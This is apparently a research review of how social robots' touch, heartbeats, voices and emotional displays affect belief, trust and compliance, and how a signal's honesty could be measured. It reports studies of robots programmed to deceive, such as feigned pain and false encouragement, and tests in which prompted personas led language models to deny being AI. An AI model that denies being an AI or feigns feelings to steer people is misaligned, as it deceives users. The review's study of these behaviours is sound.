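Nakagawa, Shiomi and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Robot's Active Touch on People's Motivation*, tested whether touch makes people work harder. A robot 42 cm tall asked 30 students to repeatedly drag circles into a square on a computer screen for as long as they liked, up to a hidden limit of ten minutes. Ten students held the robot's hand while it asked, ten held its hand while it stroked theirs with a soft sponge hand, and ten had no contact.

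The students whose hands the robot stroked worked significantly longer and moved more circles than either other group. Holding the robot's hand made no difference. The correlation between students' trust in the robot and the number of circles they moved was −0.02, and their ratings of its friendliness didn't significantly predict their effort either.

In a longer account of this research, Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2016) reported that people worked harder both when the robot touched them and when they touched the robot. The second finding conflicts with the 2011 result. With ten people in a group, a few unusually patient students could produce or hide such a difference. Feeling the touch does seem to matter. *Tactile Stimulus is Essential to Increase Motivation for Touch Interaction* (2021) reports that a touch in virtual reality increased people's motivation for a dull task only when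 they felt it on their skin.

Some of the same researchers later built Moffuly, a two-metre-tall robot that looks like a teddy bear. It asked 36 people for a hug and chatted with them for ten minutes. It hugged half of them back and patted them as they talked. At the end, it said it was collecting money for earthquake victims.

Eleven of the 18 people the robot had hugged gave money, compared with eight of the other 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hugged group gave significantly more on average, but both groups averaged under 140 yen, little more than a dollar. The hugged group didn't have a better overall impression of the robot than the other group did.

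Hoffmann and Krämer's robot counsellor asked students whether they were interested in a course in business English. Of those who gave a clear answer, 17 of the 21 whose hands it patted said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 it didn't touch. Saying yes didn't commit them to enrolling. When the experimenter then dropped some papers, the students the robot had touched were not significantly more likely to help pick them up. They also didn't rate the robot as warmer or more likeable.

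Willemse and his colleagues found no effect of robot touch on generosity in either of their experiments. In the first, the robot asked people to give some of a five-euro bonus to the Red Cross. The median gift was three euros with touch and two without, but the difference wasn't significant. Nearly everyone gave something, perhaps because the money was an unexpected extra. In the second experiment, touch didn't make people more willing to donate to robot research or to stay and fill in more questionnaires.

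Touch might also affect how people react to unfair offers. Hoffmann and Krämer describe an experiment in which a robot touched people's arms while they received unfair offers of money. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the touch dampened their sense of unfairness, but it didn't change how they behaved.

There is very little evidence that touch increases compliance. The 2011 experiment on effort, the hugging experiment, Hoffmann and Krämer's study and the two by Willemse and his colleagues had only 220 participants in total. The robots asked for a few minutes' work, a little money or an expression of interest, and none gave advice that could be wrong. The results can't show whether a robot's touch would lead someone to take the wrong tablet or sign a bad contract.

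### What haptic cues suggest about a robot

Some haptic cues suggest facts about the robot, while others can soothe without suggesting anything. The difference depends on what people are likely to infer:

| Cue | Likely inference | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| A stroke or pat | The robot is trying to comfort or encourage me | The touch has that purpose |
| Body-like warmth | Something alive is close to me | A living body |
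| Steady breathing or a steady heartbeat | This thing has a living body | Lungs or a heart |
| A pulse that suddenly quickens | It is excited or afraid | An aroused state that the pulse follows |
| A plain vibration | A motor is running | A running motor |

A steady heartbeat can suggest that a robot is alive, but it doesn't indicate the robot's mood, because it is the same whatever happens. A changing heartbeat can also suggest emotion. If a toy bear's pulse races whenever a child puts it down, she may conclude that it is afraid of being alone. Even if the pulse followed a variable that also guided the bear's behaviour, as Kismet's expressions do, it would still suggest a heart that the bear doesn't have.

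Warmth is harder to classify. It misleads nobody in a hot-water bottle, but in a humanoid robot's hand it can change what people believe about the robot. Hoffmann and Krämer describe an experiment by Nie and others in which people watched a horror film with a small humanoid robot. Those who held its hand, warmed by a heat pad, found the robot more humanlike and trustworthy than those who held a cold hand or none. They also felt more friendship towards it than people who held no hand, but more fear of it too.

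Warmth from a heat pad is no evidence that a robot deserves trust, so the trust ratings are the clearest sign in these experiments that a haptic cue can give people an unjustified belief. The ratings don't show, however, that people would have relied on the robot.

### Is a heartbeat any different from a rocking chair?

A maker of these robots could object that a soothing rhythm isn't a claim. A rocking chair calms people by moving, and nobody considers it a deceptive imitation of a mother. If a robot's heartbeat works in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether people recognise it as a heartbeat.

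Borgstedt, Macdonald and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Soothing Sensations*. They showed 30 adults three clips from horror films. Participants watched one clip alone, one with the robot seal Paro on their lap, and one with Paro again, this time with a vibrating patch on its back. The patch looped a recorded heartbeat at 80% of the participant's resting heart rate. The researchers didn't tell participants what the vibration was meant to be, and interviewed them about the experience.

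Most people preferred Paro with the vibration and said it made them calmer. But the few who didn't recognise a heartbeat tended to find the vibration odd or mechanical, and one thought the device might be taking a pulse. Everyone felt the same kind of vibration, so its rhythm can't fully explain the comfort. However, the researchers didn't choose who would recognise a heartbeat, and people who disliked the feeling may have been less inclined to think of one.

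People can also recognise a heartbeat without believing that one is there. Most participants knew the heartbeat was artificial, and it still comforted them. Similarly, a recording of waves can relax someone by reminding them of the sea, without making them think they are on a beach.

One participant felt that the seal with the heartbeat "understood me better" and was responding to their moods. Paro does react to touch, but the researchers had fixed the speed of the heartbeat before the film began, so the heartbeat couldn't respond to anyone's mood. Another participant said it felt as if the seal was enjoying the stroking and trying to return the affection.

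These participants may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. We can't tell from the interviews whether they really thought the seal knew how they felt. One person described an effect much more like a rocking chair's, saying the steady rhythm had helped level out their breathing. The objection is convincing for that person, but not for someone who comes away thinking the robot understood.

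Researchers could test the two explanations by giving everyone the same pulse and telling some people it was a heartbeat and others it was a massage. If both groups became equally calm, designers could offer the rhythm without suggesting a living body. Borgstedt and colleagues' interviews suggest that the massage would comfort fewer people, which gives companies a reason to prefer the heartbeat.

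Designers are trying to make such cues more lifelike, as the title of *Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch* (2025) indicates. In the experiment with Paro, some people could see the cables leading to the patch and found it hard to think of the vibration as part of the robot. Borgstedt and colleagues recommend generating the heartbeat inside the robot, which would also remove a visible reminder that the robot is artificial.

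## Do people object to false displays, and does disclosure help?

Most of the people who held Paro knew that its heartbeat was artificial and liked it anyway. Companies may be wrong to infer from this that customers don't mind false displays in general. The heartbeat required nothing from the people holding Paro, and people may object more to a display that leaves them worse off.

### A robot that feigns pain

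For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) surveyed 498 people online. Each person read one of three short stories the researchers wrote to illustrate Danaher's three types of deception.

In the first story, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Her husband died about three years ago, but when she asks when he will be home, the robot says he will be there soon. In the second, Alex rents a holiday house where a cleaning robot secretly records video. In the third, a robot helps a shop worker called Anita carry a couch and says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

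Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, then rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100 and how much they approved of it from −100 to 100.

| Story | Called it deceptive | Average deceptiveness | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 55% | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secret recording | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Feigned pain | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

The feigned pain is the closest of the three to an emotional display. People found it about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pain, so they can't have been objecting only to the falsehood. The lie spares Maria some grief, but the robot's complaint leaves somebody else to carry the couch. Rosero and colleagues suggest that having to do the robot's work may explain the disapproval. People might have liked the robot if it had complained but kept lifting.

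The researchers expected more people to be unsure about the feigned pain than about the other two stories, because philosophers disagree about such cases. But 38 of the 166 people who read that story were unsure, about the same proportion as for the others. They had been told, though, that the robot was "unable to have feelings". This settles the point Danaher and Turkle disagree about, so the survey can't show what people think when they don't know whether a robot feels anything.

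Participants also suggested justifications for the robot's behaviour. More than half of those who read about Maria gave one of the common justifications, usually that the lie prevented harm or spared her feelings. Only 45 people did so for the feigned pain, and 44 of them said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Another 38 said nothing could justify it. One participant wrote, "It's not harming anyone; it's just trying to be more relatable", although the feigned pain had left a worker to deal with the couch.

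When asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive, few people named the robot's makers, which is good news for companies that sell emotional robots. About 80% of those who read about the secret recording named someone besides the robot, usually the owner or manager of the house. About 75% of those who read about the feigned pain named nobody else. Only 21 people mentioned the robot's programmer or creator, and only one mentioned the researchers in the story who had put the robot in the shop to study the staff. Among people who pointed out that the robot was programmed, 62% still didn't call anyone else deceptive.

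If customers blame a sulking robot and not its maker, the maker avoids much of the reputational damage that might otherwise push it to keep the robot's signals honest. Rosero and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that is consistent with this. Students who received harsh feedback while revising for an exam blamed an AI agent less if they thought it had been programmed in advance than if they thought a person was controlling it live.

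The robot in the couch story expressed pain only in words, and participants read about it instead of meeting it. A robot that groaned and slowed down without speaking would be a better test. Rosero and colleagues also used only one story for each type of deception, so the ratings may depend on the details of the rental house and couch stories.

### When people would let a robot deceive someone

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues at Penn State and Georgia Tech, reports three online surveys in the United States on when deception might be acceptable for the good of the person deceived. The surveys had 86, 82 and 78 usable responses. The deceiver was a person in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third survey added videos of most of the scenes.

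In one scene, an instructor gives false encouragement to a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, with no intention of doing so. In the other two, a player of the board game Connect 4 lets a child or an older adult win.

People mostly opposed deception when someone could get hurt. In the pill-sorting scene, 76% of answers opposed deception by a person and 86% opposed it by a robot (77% when people saw a video of the robot). Answers about the game were more divided. When the opponent was a child, 71% accepted a person's deception but only 51% accepted a robot's. With an older opponent, the figures were much closer, at 62% for a person and 60% for a robot (52% with the video).

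Melo Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes differ in more than risk, so we can't tell from these figures exactly what people objected to. The participants' explanations help. Their most common reason for rejecting any deception about the pills was that a mistake could injure or kill someone, which applies equally to a robot that silently smiles at a badly sorted tray. Of those who rejected all deception in the written pill-sorting scene with a robot, 38% took a stricter view, saying that a robot must always tell the truth.

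At least one robot has given false encouragement without words. In an experiment by Shim and Arkin with 34 participants, whose average age was 69, a robot responded to people's answers with a gesture of happy surprise, even after they had made more than two mistakes.

That experiment is one of 16 that Esposito, Rossi and Rossi reviewed in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (HRI is human-robot interaction). They looked for studies in which researchers deliberately programmed a robot to deceive participants. Some robots lost people's trust, while others kept people engaged or improved their performance. The studies' measures differed so much that the reviewers didn't try to combine the results statistically.

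Few of these studies concern emotion. The robots mostly lied, cheated at games or moved misleadingly, for instance by heading for one object and then turning to another. Only five of the 16 papers used nonverbal emotional displays, and two of those describe the same 14 people. The five papers had fewer than 200 participants in total, out of 2,663 in the review. In one of them, a robot said "I am okay" in a sad voice or "I am not okay" in a cheerful one, and the researchers measured how much people donated to it.

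The review probably understates how much relevant research exists, because Esposito and colleagues included only studies that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive. The experiment in which BERT2 looked sad after dropping an egg isn't among the 16 studies.

### Older adults who met an emotional robot

The two papers about the same 14 people report the most direct test of whether an emotional robot misleads older adults. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (*Designing Ethical Social Robots*, 2020) recruited residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90. Each resident had eight sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which talked for five to eight minutes per session about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

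For happy material, the emotional version of Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger arm movements. It did the reverse for sad material. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one. The other four people had sessions with only the neutral version.

The ten people who met both versions gave them similar ratings for trust, intelligence, likeability and how human they seemed. They saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did, and agreed more strongly with "I have feelings for Pepper". But both differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers compared the groups on more than twenty measures, so chance could easily have produced them.

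Two people became highly attached to Pepper, and both had met the emotional version. But ten of the 14 participants had met that version, so this would happen about half the time by chance.

At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, including both highly attached participants. All three found the deception acceptable, because without it the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others saw no deception. One said, "I realize it is a machine, therefore I do not find it deceptive."

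A person can know that Pepper is a machine and still wrongly believe that it enjoys their company. Asking people whether a robot has deceived them is also an unreliable way to find out, because anyone it has completely deceived will say no.

The researchers also came to doubt their methods. *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2021) concludes that there appear to be no adequate tools for assessing the ethical effects of long-term contact between older adults and social robots. In the filmed sessions, people often reacted to the content rather than to Pepper's emotions. For example, they laughed when they guessed the length of the Great Wall of China badly. Changes in people's voices followed no consistent pattern, and heart rate variability didn't differ between the two versions. The skin conductance readings were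 far too low to be usable, although the same sensor had worked on the researchers' colleagues.

van Maris and colleagues ask whether researchers should go on developing social robots if they can't measure the harm. The study doesn't quite justify such a drastic question. They had deliberately kept Pepper's emotions mild, and 14 people are too few to reveal any but very large effects. Better sensors wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because a racing heart can't show whether someone thinks the robot is sad.

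### Deception without a settled belief

The people who met Pepper were cognitively healthy. In *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants who had dementia. Many of them responded to robots as living things. When a baby-like robot called Hiro cried, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Some people became upset because a robotic cat kept meowing and they couldn't work out what it wanted.

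People's beliefs about the robots also changed from one moment to the next. One participant saw a robotic cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it purred and seemed to breathe. Another told Paro that he loved it and then, while scratching its stomach, said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

Most definitions of deception assume that a person either has a false belief or doesn't, which makes such cases hard to classify. Wang and colleagues propose a definition based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). With Type 1 thinking, a person might take a purring robot for a cat, while Type 2 thinking would let them notice that it has never jumped off the table. On this definition, robotic deception occurs when Type 1 dominates Type 2 and the person therefore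 misinterprets the robot's artificial nature.

The proposal explains why a robot might deceive the same person one day but not the next. It also explains why dementia increases the risk, since it can weaken the deliberate thinking that would correct a first impression. The proposal suggests that a simulated heartbeat or breathing deserves particular scrutiny, because these cues keep prompting the automatic response.

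But the definition leaves out people who reach a false belief through careful, Type 2 thinking. An owner might observe her robot for months, find its behaviour consistent and wrongly conclude that it is fond of her. The definition also doesn't depend on what the robot's makers did, so it would count a robot vacuum cleaner as deceiving someone who half wakes in the night and mistakes it for a cat.

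The 26 studies mostly report what carers and researchers saw, and nobody can directly observe what a person is thinking. A woman who feeds a robotic cat may believe that it is hungry, or she may be enjoying a game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deception is hard to tell apart from playing along.

### Children

There is even less evidence about children. Melo Cruz and colleagues asked adults, but no children, whether a robot may deceive a child. A third of those who rejected all deception in the written swimming scene said the child might come to distrust robots or teachers. Esposito and colleagues describe the participants in their 16 studies as young and older adults.

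The necklace experiment with QTrobot showed that a false display can guide children's choices, but not that the children believed the robot was disappointed. They may have thought they were following the rules of the activity.

Researchers could ask people what they believe about a robot. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Joshi and others in which a preschool teacher read a book about baby seals to children and care-home residents. The group then met two Paro robots and discussed whether each was a living thing, a baby seal or a robot. Also asking whether Paro likes being stroked would come closer to the belief that worries critics of emotional robots.

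### "I am a machine" and "I am not sad"

Disclosure can mean telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or that its displays don't reflect feelings. These statements correct different mistakes. A woman whose companion robot slumps when she refuses a game may mistakenly think that she hurt its feelings. She already knows that it is a machine, so telling her that again won't correct the mistake.

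In one of the dementia studies, a man called Max received only the first kind of disclosure. A member of staff accurately introduced Paro to him as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Staff also told him that the robot seemed to like him. When Paro cooed and looked at him, Max cheered and said, "Yes, you like me."

Developers can easily defend the statement "I am a machine". The claim "This tone reflects no feeling" is harder to defend, because a language model may have functional emotions and nobody yet knows for certain whether it feels anything. Developers can avoid this problem by explaining what triggers the display. For example, anyone can check the statement "I lower my head whenever someone says no" by saying no a few times, without needing a theory of emotion.

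### Do voice assistants admit to being machines?

Developers haven't made models reliable at even the simpler disclosure, that they are AIs. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, propose that a model should always say it is an AI when someone directly asks. A label on a screen is no use during a phone call, and a business can leave it out, but behavior trained into the model would be present wherever the model is used.

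Researchers tested six models in text and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech as well. They asked questions such as "Are you a human?" in 20 different ways and changed the system prompt to see what would prevent an honest answer. They ran 7,000 tests on each model in text and 42,000 on each voice model in speech, where they asked the questions in six synthetic voices.

With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models nearly always said they were AI, though EVI did so much less often. When the prompt included a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of the text models. When the prompt included an instruction never to say they were AI, the rate in text fell below 1.5% for every model. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to such prompts didn't raise the rate above 25%.

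Speech made no consistent difference to disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed. Developers have since released much newer voice models, so these rates are probably out of date. The tests also used only single questions in English, whereas a real caller might become suspicious and ask again.

A model could pass all of these tests and still mislead people about its feelings. Gausen and colleagues deliberately exclude questions about roles and relationships, so a companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" as long as it admits to being an AI when asked. They reasonably want to protect role-play that users have chosen. But the tests only cover questions about identity, which also leaves out questions like "Did I upset you?" A companion that says "I'm an AI" in a wounded voice therefore fully meets their standard.

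Their approach also relies on people asking. Someone who suspects a caller is synthetic can ask, but few people would think to ask a kitchen speaker whether its sympathy means anything. Developers would probably have to explain emotional displays before anyone asked, perhaps when the owner sets up the device.

### Does knowing make a difference?

Nearly everyone in the experiments on robots' faces, gestures and touch could see that they were dealing with a machine. Many responded to its displays anyway, so this knowledge doesn't cancel the displays' effect. It is harder to say whether it weakens the effect, because these experiments had no group that believed the robot was alive.

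Saying what a display is for may have more effect. What the robotic nurse said about stroking people changed whether they welcomed the touch, but had no detectable effect on their physical responses.

According to Melo Cruz and colleagues, most studies have found that people who learn a robot has deceived them think worse of it, trust it less and are less keen to deal with it again, although at least one study found no such effect. In another study, a robot lost trust merely by suggesting that it could lie. This gives companies a reason not to disclose that a robot's emotional displays are simulated, because a robot that announced "My sad face is only an animation" might lose trust that a less candid competitor would keep.

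Lower trust doesn't always help users. If the man with the blood pressure tablets learns that his robot's worried voice is an act, he may ignore correct reminders as well as wrong ones. Disclosure helps him only if he stops treating the voice as evidence and judges the robot by whether its past reminders were right.

None of these studies tested whether disclosure improves people's reliance on a robot. An experiment could give everyone the same expressive robot and the same mixture of good and bad advice. The robot would tell one group nothing, remind a second that it is a machine, and tell a third what triggers its worried voice. If the third group rejected more of the bad advice and still took the good, disclosure would have improved their reliance on the robot, but it would have achieved very little if they only liked the robot less.

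### Should synthetic voices sound artificial?

One proposal is for developers to make every synthetic voice sound audibly artificial, for example by adding a slight metallic buzz. Listeners used to be able to identify machines by their robotic tones and odd phrasing, but Gausen and colleagues warn that these clues are no longer reliable. A deliberate buzz would provide a clue throughout the call, even for people who never think to ask whether they're talking to a machine. It might also affect the automatic thinking that a spoken notice at the start of a call doesn't.

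But it might not do so for long. Gausen and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were polite to crude synthetic voices and attributed personalities to them. In the experiment on medical advice, a flat, mechanical voice influenced people about as much as an expressive one. And a voice can sound both artificial and emotional, as Shimi's wordless humming does.

An artificial sound could also make speech harder to follow. The older adults who met Pepper could hear the robot but had trouble making out its words, and van Maris and colleagues had to add subtitles. The participants blamed themselves rather than the robot. A compulsory buzz would probably be hardest on people with poor hearing. It would also be unfair to people who can't speak and use a synthesiser as their own voice, so any rule would need an exception for them. The rule also wouldn't stop fraudsters, who would leave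 the buzz out.

The case for adding an artificial buzz to a machine's voice is strongest where people might mistake the machine for a human, as on an unexpected phone call. The buzz would correct that mistake as soon as the machine spoke. It would do much less for the owner of a companion robot, who can already see that it is a machine.

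## How could the honesty of a nonverbal signal be measured?

A buzz can stop a caller from mistaking a machine for a person, but it can't show whether the machine's sympathetic tone is honest. An evaluator could test a signal's honesty in three ways. A state test compares the signal with something inside the system, such as its uncertainty or battery level. A belief test measures what people believe after they see, hear or feel the signal. A reliance test measures what they do, especially whether they follow wrong advice.

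A display can pass one of these tests and fail another, as some invented cases show:

| Display | State test | Belief test | Reliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reception robot says the same cheerful "hello" to everyone | Fails, because the tone never varies | Passes, because visitors take it as a greeting | Passes, because it doesn't affect whose advice they take |
| A toy bear's simulated pulse quickens as its battery runs down | Passes for battery level | Fails, because a child thinks the bear is frightened | Passes, because she treats its suggestions as she did before |
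| A satnav's voice grows urgent as a turn gets closer | Passes for distance | Passes, because drivers know what the urgency means | Fails, because they follow wrong directions more often |

### Does the display track a state of the system?

Suppose a robot lowers its head when its battery is low. An evaluator checks the battery and the robot's posture at 500 moments over a month. The battery is low at 50 of those moments, and the head is down at 45 of the 50. The head is also down at 9 of the other 450. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

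likelihood ratio = P(display | state) ÷ P(display | no state) = 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45

Multiplying the odds of a low battery by this ratio gives the odds after someone sees the lowered head. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

A tone that never varies has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally probable whatever state the system is in, so hearing it doesn't change the odds. A ratio below 1 means the display is evidence against the state it suggests, as when a voice sounds calmest while the system is under the most strain.

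The ratio has two limitations. A permanently flat voice and a permanently loving one both score 1, although the loving voice is much more likely to give somebody a false belief. The ratio also applies only to the state the evaluator chose. The lowered head is excellent evidence of a low battery, but an owner may misread it as disappointment. The evaluator should find out what people think a display means before deciding which state to compare it with.

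Holthaus and colleagues judge a signal's honesty by the information the robot has, not by the facts. If a faulty gauge reads "low" when the battery is full, the lowered head is still honest by their standard. An evaluator could calculate the ratio twice, once against the gauge reading and once against the battery's actual charge. A robot that does well on the first measure and badly on the second needs a new sensor but no change to its animation.

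Even a high ratio can occur without the internal state affecting the signal. For example, a user's mention of an overdose might make a voice model sound worried and also activate an internal state, without either affecting the other. Someone with access to the model can check by strengthening or weakening the state while keeping the conversation the same, and listening for a change in the voice.

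### Does the voice sound as sure as it should?

Uncertainty is one of the easier states to test, because an evaluator can look up the right answers. She records a few hundred spoken answers, all with the same simple wording, such as "It's the Danube". Listeners then say how likely the speaker seems to think it is that the answer is right, from 0 to 100%. She groups answers that sound about equally sure and compares each group with its accuracy:

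calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between perceived confidence and accuracy)

Suppose a voice assistant gives 200 answers. It sounds 90% sure of 120 of them, and 84 of those (70%) are right. It sounds 60% sure of the other 80, and 44 of those (55%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so on average the assistant sounds 14 percentage points too sure.

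A voice can have a low calibration error even if its tone doesn't help listeners tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, 128 of the 200 answers (64%) are right, so a voice that always sounded exactly 64% sure would have a calibration error of zero. The likelihood ratio measures how well the tone separates right answers from wrong ones. The voice in the example uses the confident tone for 66% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so its ratio is about 1.3. The voice that always sounded 64% sure would have a ratio of 1, because its tone would be the same for right and wrong answers.

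Listeners may not use percentages consistently, and one person's 90% may be another's 70%. *Yule's Y* avoids the problem because it needs only two categories of confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it for uncertainty that language models express in words, and calibration error for uncertainty they express in numbers. For a voice, the formula would be:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) ÷ (√(ad) + √(bc))

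Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers given in a confident tone, and c and d are the same counts for a hesitant tone. Y is 0 if tone and accuracy are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For the 200 answers, Y is 0.16.

Software could replace some of the listeners. Besides slow, quiet and halting speech, *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists a longer delay before answering, less steady volume and more variable pitch as signs of doubt. Counting "um"s is a poor substitute because it misses gradual changes in tone, and automatic transcripts may leave some "um"s out. Even a program that measures all these signs needs to be checked against listeners' judgments, since the aim is to learn how sure the voice sounds to people.

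Comparing tone with accuracy also leaves out the system's internal confidence. A model that guesses correctly should still sound unsure. Researchers estimate a language model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how well its answers agree. In written answers, the wording matches this confidence poorly. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of a model's explanations and its internal certainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that the same hedging phrase goes with quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. *MetaFaith*, by Liu, Yona and colleagues, likewise concludes that language models largely fail to match their wording to their uncertainty.

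Measurement is harder for speech because the words and the voice can convey different levels of confidence. An assistant that says "possibly" in a confident tone would need two calibration scores, one for its words and one for its voice.

### Why feelings offer no agreed ground truth

An evaluator can measure a robot's battery charge with a voltmeter and check a voice assistant's answer against an encyclopaedia. But to calculate a likelihood ratio for a signal of sadness, she would first have to separate the moments when the machine was sad from those when it wasn't, and there is no agreed way to do this.

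A researcher could ask the system what state it is in, but its training shaped what it reports about itself. She could instead judge by its behaviour, as Danaher would, or look for a functional emotion inside the model. Suppose a voice trembles on 100 occasions. An internal representation of fear might be active on 70 of them, and the system might act cautiously on 30. Someone who thinks that fear requires a living body would count none, because on that view the machine is never afraid. P(display | state) would then be undefined, and so would any ratio that uses it.

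People disagree about which data would show that a robot's fear is genuine, so more data won't settle the question. An evaluator could still report that a tremor is eight times as likely when a particular, named representation is active. Engineers and regulators could check that result whatever they think fear is. But if she reported that "the robot's fear is eight times likelier to be genuine", she would be claiming something she hadn't measured.

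### What do people come to believe?

In *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026) propose that deception arises when people's everyday picture of a robot doesn't match the scientific one. To measure this mismatch, an evaluator needs to know what the everyday picture is.

A researcher can use belief probes, which are questions about the machine with right or wrong answers. After a companion robot slumps, she might ask its owner, "Will it ask you to play again within the hour?" or "Would it have slumped if you had said no by pressing a button?"

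She also needs a second group of people who meet the same robot without the slump:

false belief due to the display = share who answer wrongly with the display − share who answer wrongly without it

Suppose 40% of people who see the slump wrongly think that the robot will leave them alone, compared with 15% of people who don't see it. The slump then accounts for 25 percentage points of the error rate. This comparison matters because people readily attribute mental states to machines. Ciardo and colleagues adapted a standard psychological test for a robot that was neither social nor humanoid, and their exploratory results suggest that people easily credited it with mental states such as false beliefs.

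People who say that a robot is "sulking" may only be speaking loosely. A small reward for each correct prediction would encourage them to say what they expect. But answers to "Was the robot sad?" can't be rewarded this way, because there is no ground truth to check them against. The state test fails for the same reason. An evaluator can record how many people answer yes and how much the display raises that number, but whether to call the answer false depends on a theory of emotion.

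Asking about sadness can also put the idea into someone's head, so it helps to let people describe the machine first. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had 1,101 people chat in text with a more or a less humanlike version of Google's Gemini, then write a short paragraph about it. A program called AnthroScore estimated how much more naturally "he" or "she" would fit into each description than "it". Descriptions of the more humanlike version scored higher. People who used that version also rated its human-likeness 4 out of 5 on average on the Godspeed questionnaire, compared with 3.25 for the other version.

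Two further questionnaires are common in research on robots. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale has 18 items on warmth, competence and discomfort. The Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale includes sociability and animacy, meaning how alive the robot seems. Rogel and colleagues drew on both when they showed people the desktop robot Reachy Mini acting out emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, its sociability averaged 5.07 when it acted amused and 2.66 when it acted angry. Its average animacy stayed between 3.02 and 3.44 for all ten emotions.

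In their results, people rated the robot as more trustworthy when its expression looked more positive to them (a correlation of 0.31). The robot had only moved and made noises for ten seconds, and had given no advice that could be right or wrong. A questionnaire that asks how trustworthy a robot is may therefore partly measure whether it seems to be in a good mood.

Mind-attribution questionnaires come closer to measuring the belief that worries critics of emotional robots, which is that the machine has feelings. Respondents judge whether a machine can feel pain or fear, for example, and separately whether it can remember or plan. Participants rated Buracchio and colleagues' emotional robot higher than their neutral one on the questions about feeling.

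An evaluator also can't assume that a smile makes people believe the smiler is happy. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on human faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl for other reasons. As an invented example, if a man scowls in 30% of his angry moments and 10% of his other moments, his scowl has a likelihood ratio of only 3. A robot's lowered head could be far better evidence of a low battery than a human scowl is of anger.

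This weak link limits what tests of emotional speech can show. *When Machines Speak with Feeling* describes an experiment in which 38 people sorted recordings into five categories, such as happy, sad and afraid. They were right 79.82% of the time for human voices and 72.65% for synthetic ones. The scores show that people largely agree on what a sad voice sounds like, but not that anyone thought the speaker was sad, since a listener can recognise grief in a radio play while knowing that the actor is fine.

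### What does the display make people do?

To test how a voice affects reliance on advice, a researcher can vary only the voice and make some of the advice wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used a similar design with text. It randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident wording to each explanation, whether or not the explanation contained an error, and checked that the versions didn't differ in superficial ways such as length. For speech, a researcher could use one synthetic speaker throughout and check that the warm recordings are as easy to understand as the neutral ones.

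Suppose an assistant gives people 100 recommendations about which of two bus routes is faster. Seventy are right and 30 are wrong. This invented table shows what happens with each voice:

| | Neutral voice | Warm voice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people follow, out of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice that people follow, out of 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Total compliance, out of 100 | 72 | 90 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 72 |

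With the warm voice, people follow 6 more correct recommendations but also 12 more wrong ones, because they reject only 6 of the 30 wrong recommendations instead of 18. A company that counted only compliance would see the rise from 72 to 90 as an improvement.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, separates people's discernment from their general willingness to say yes. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is:

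d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. For the two voices:

- Neutral: H = 60 ÷ 70 = 0.857 and F = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.400, so d′ = 1.07 − (−0.25) = 1.32.
- Warm: H = 66 ÷ 70 = 0.943 and F = 24 ÷ 30 = 0.800, so d′ = 1.58 − 0.84 = 0.74.

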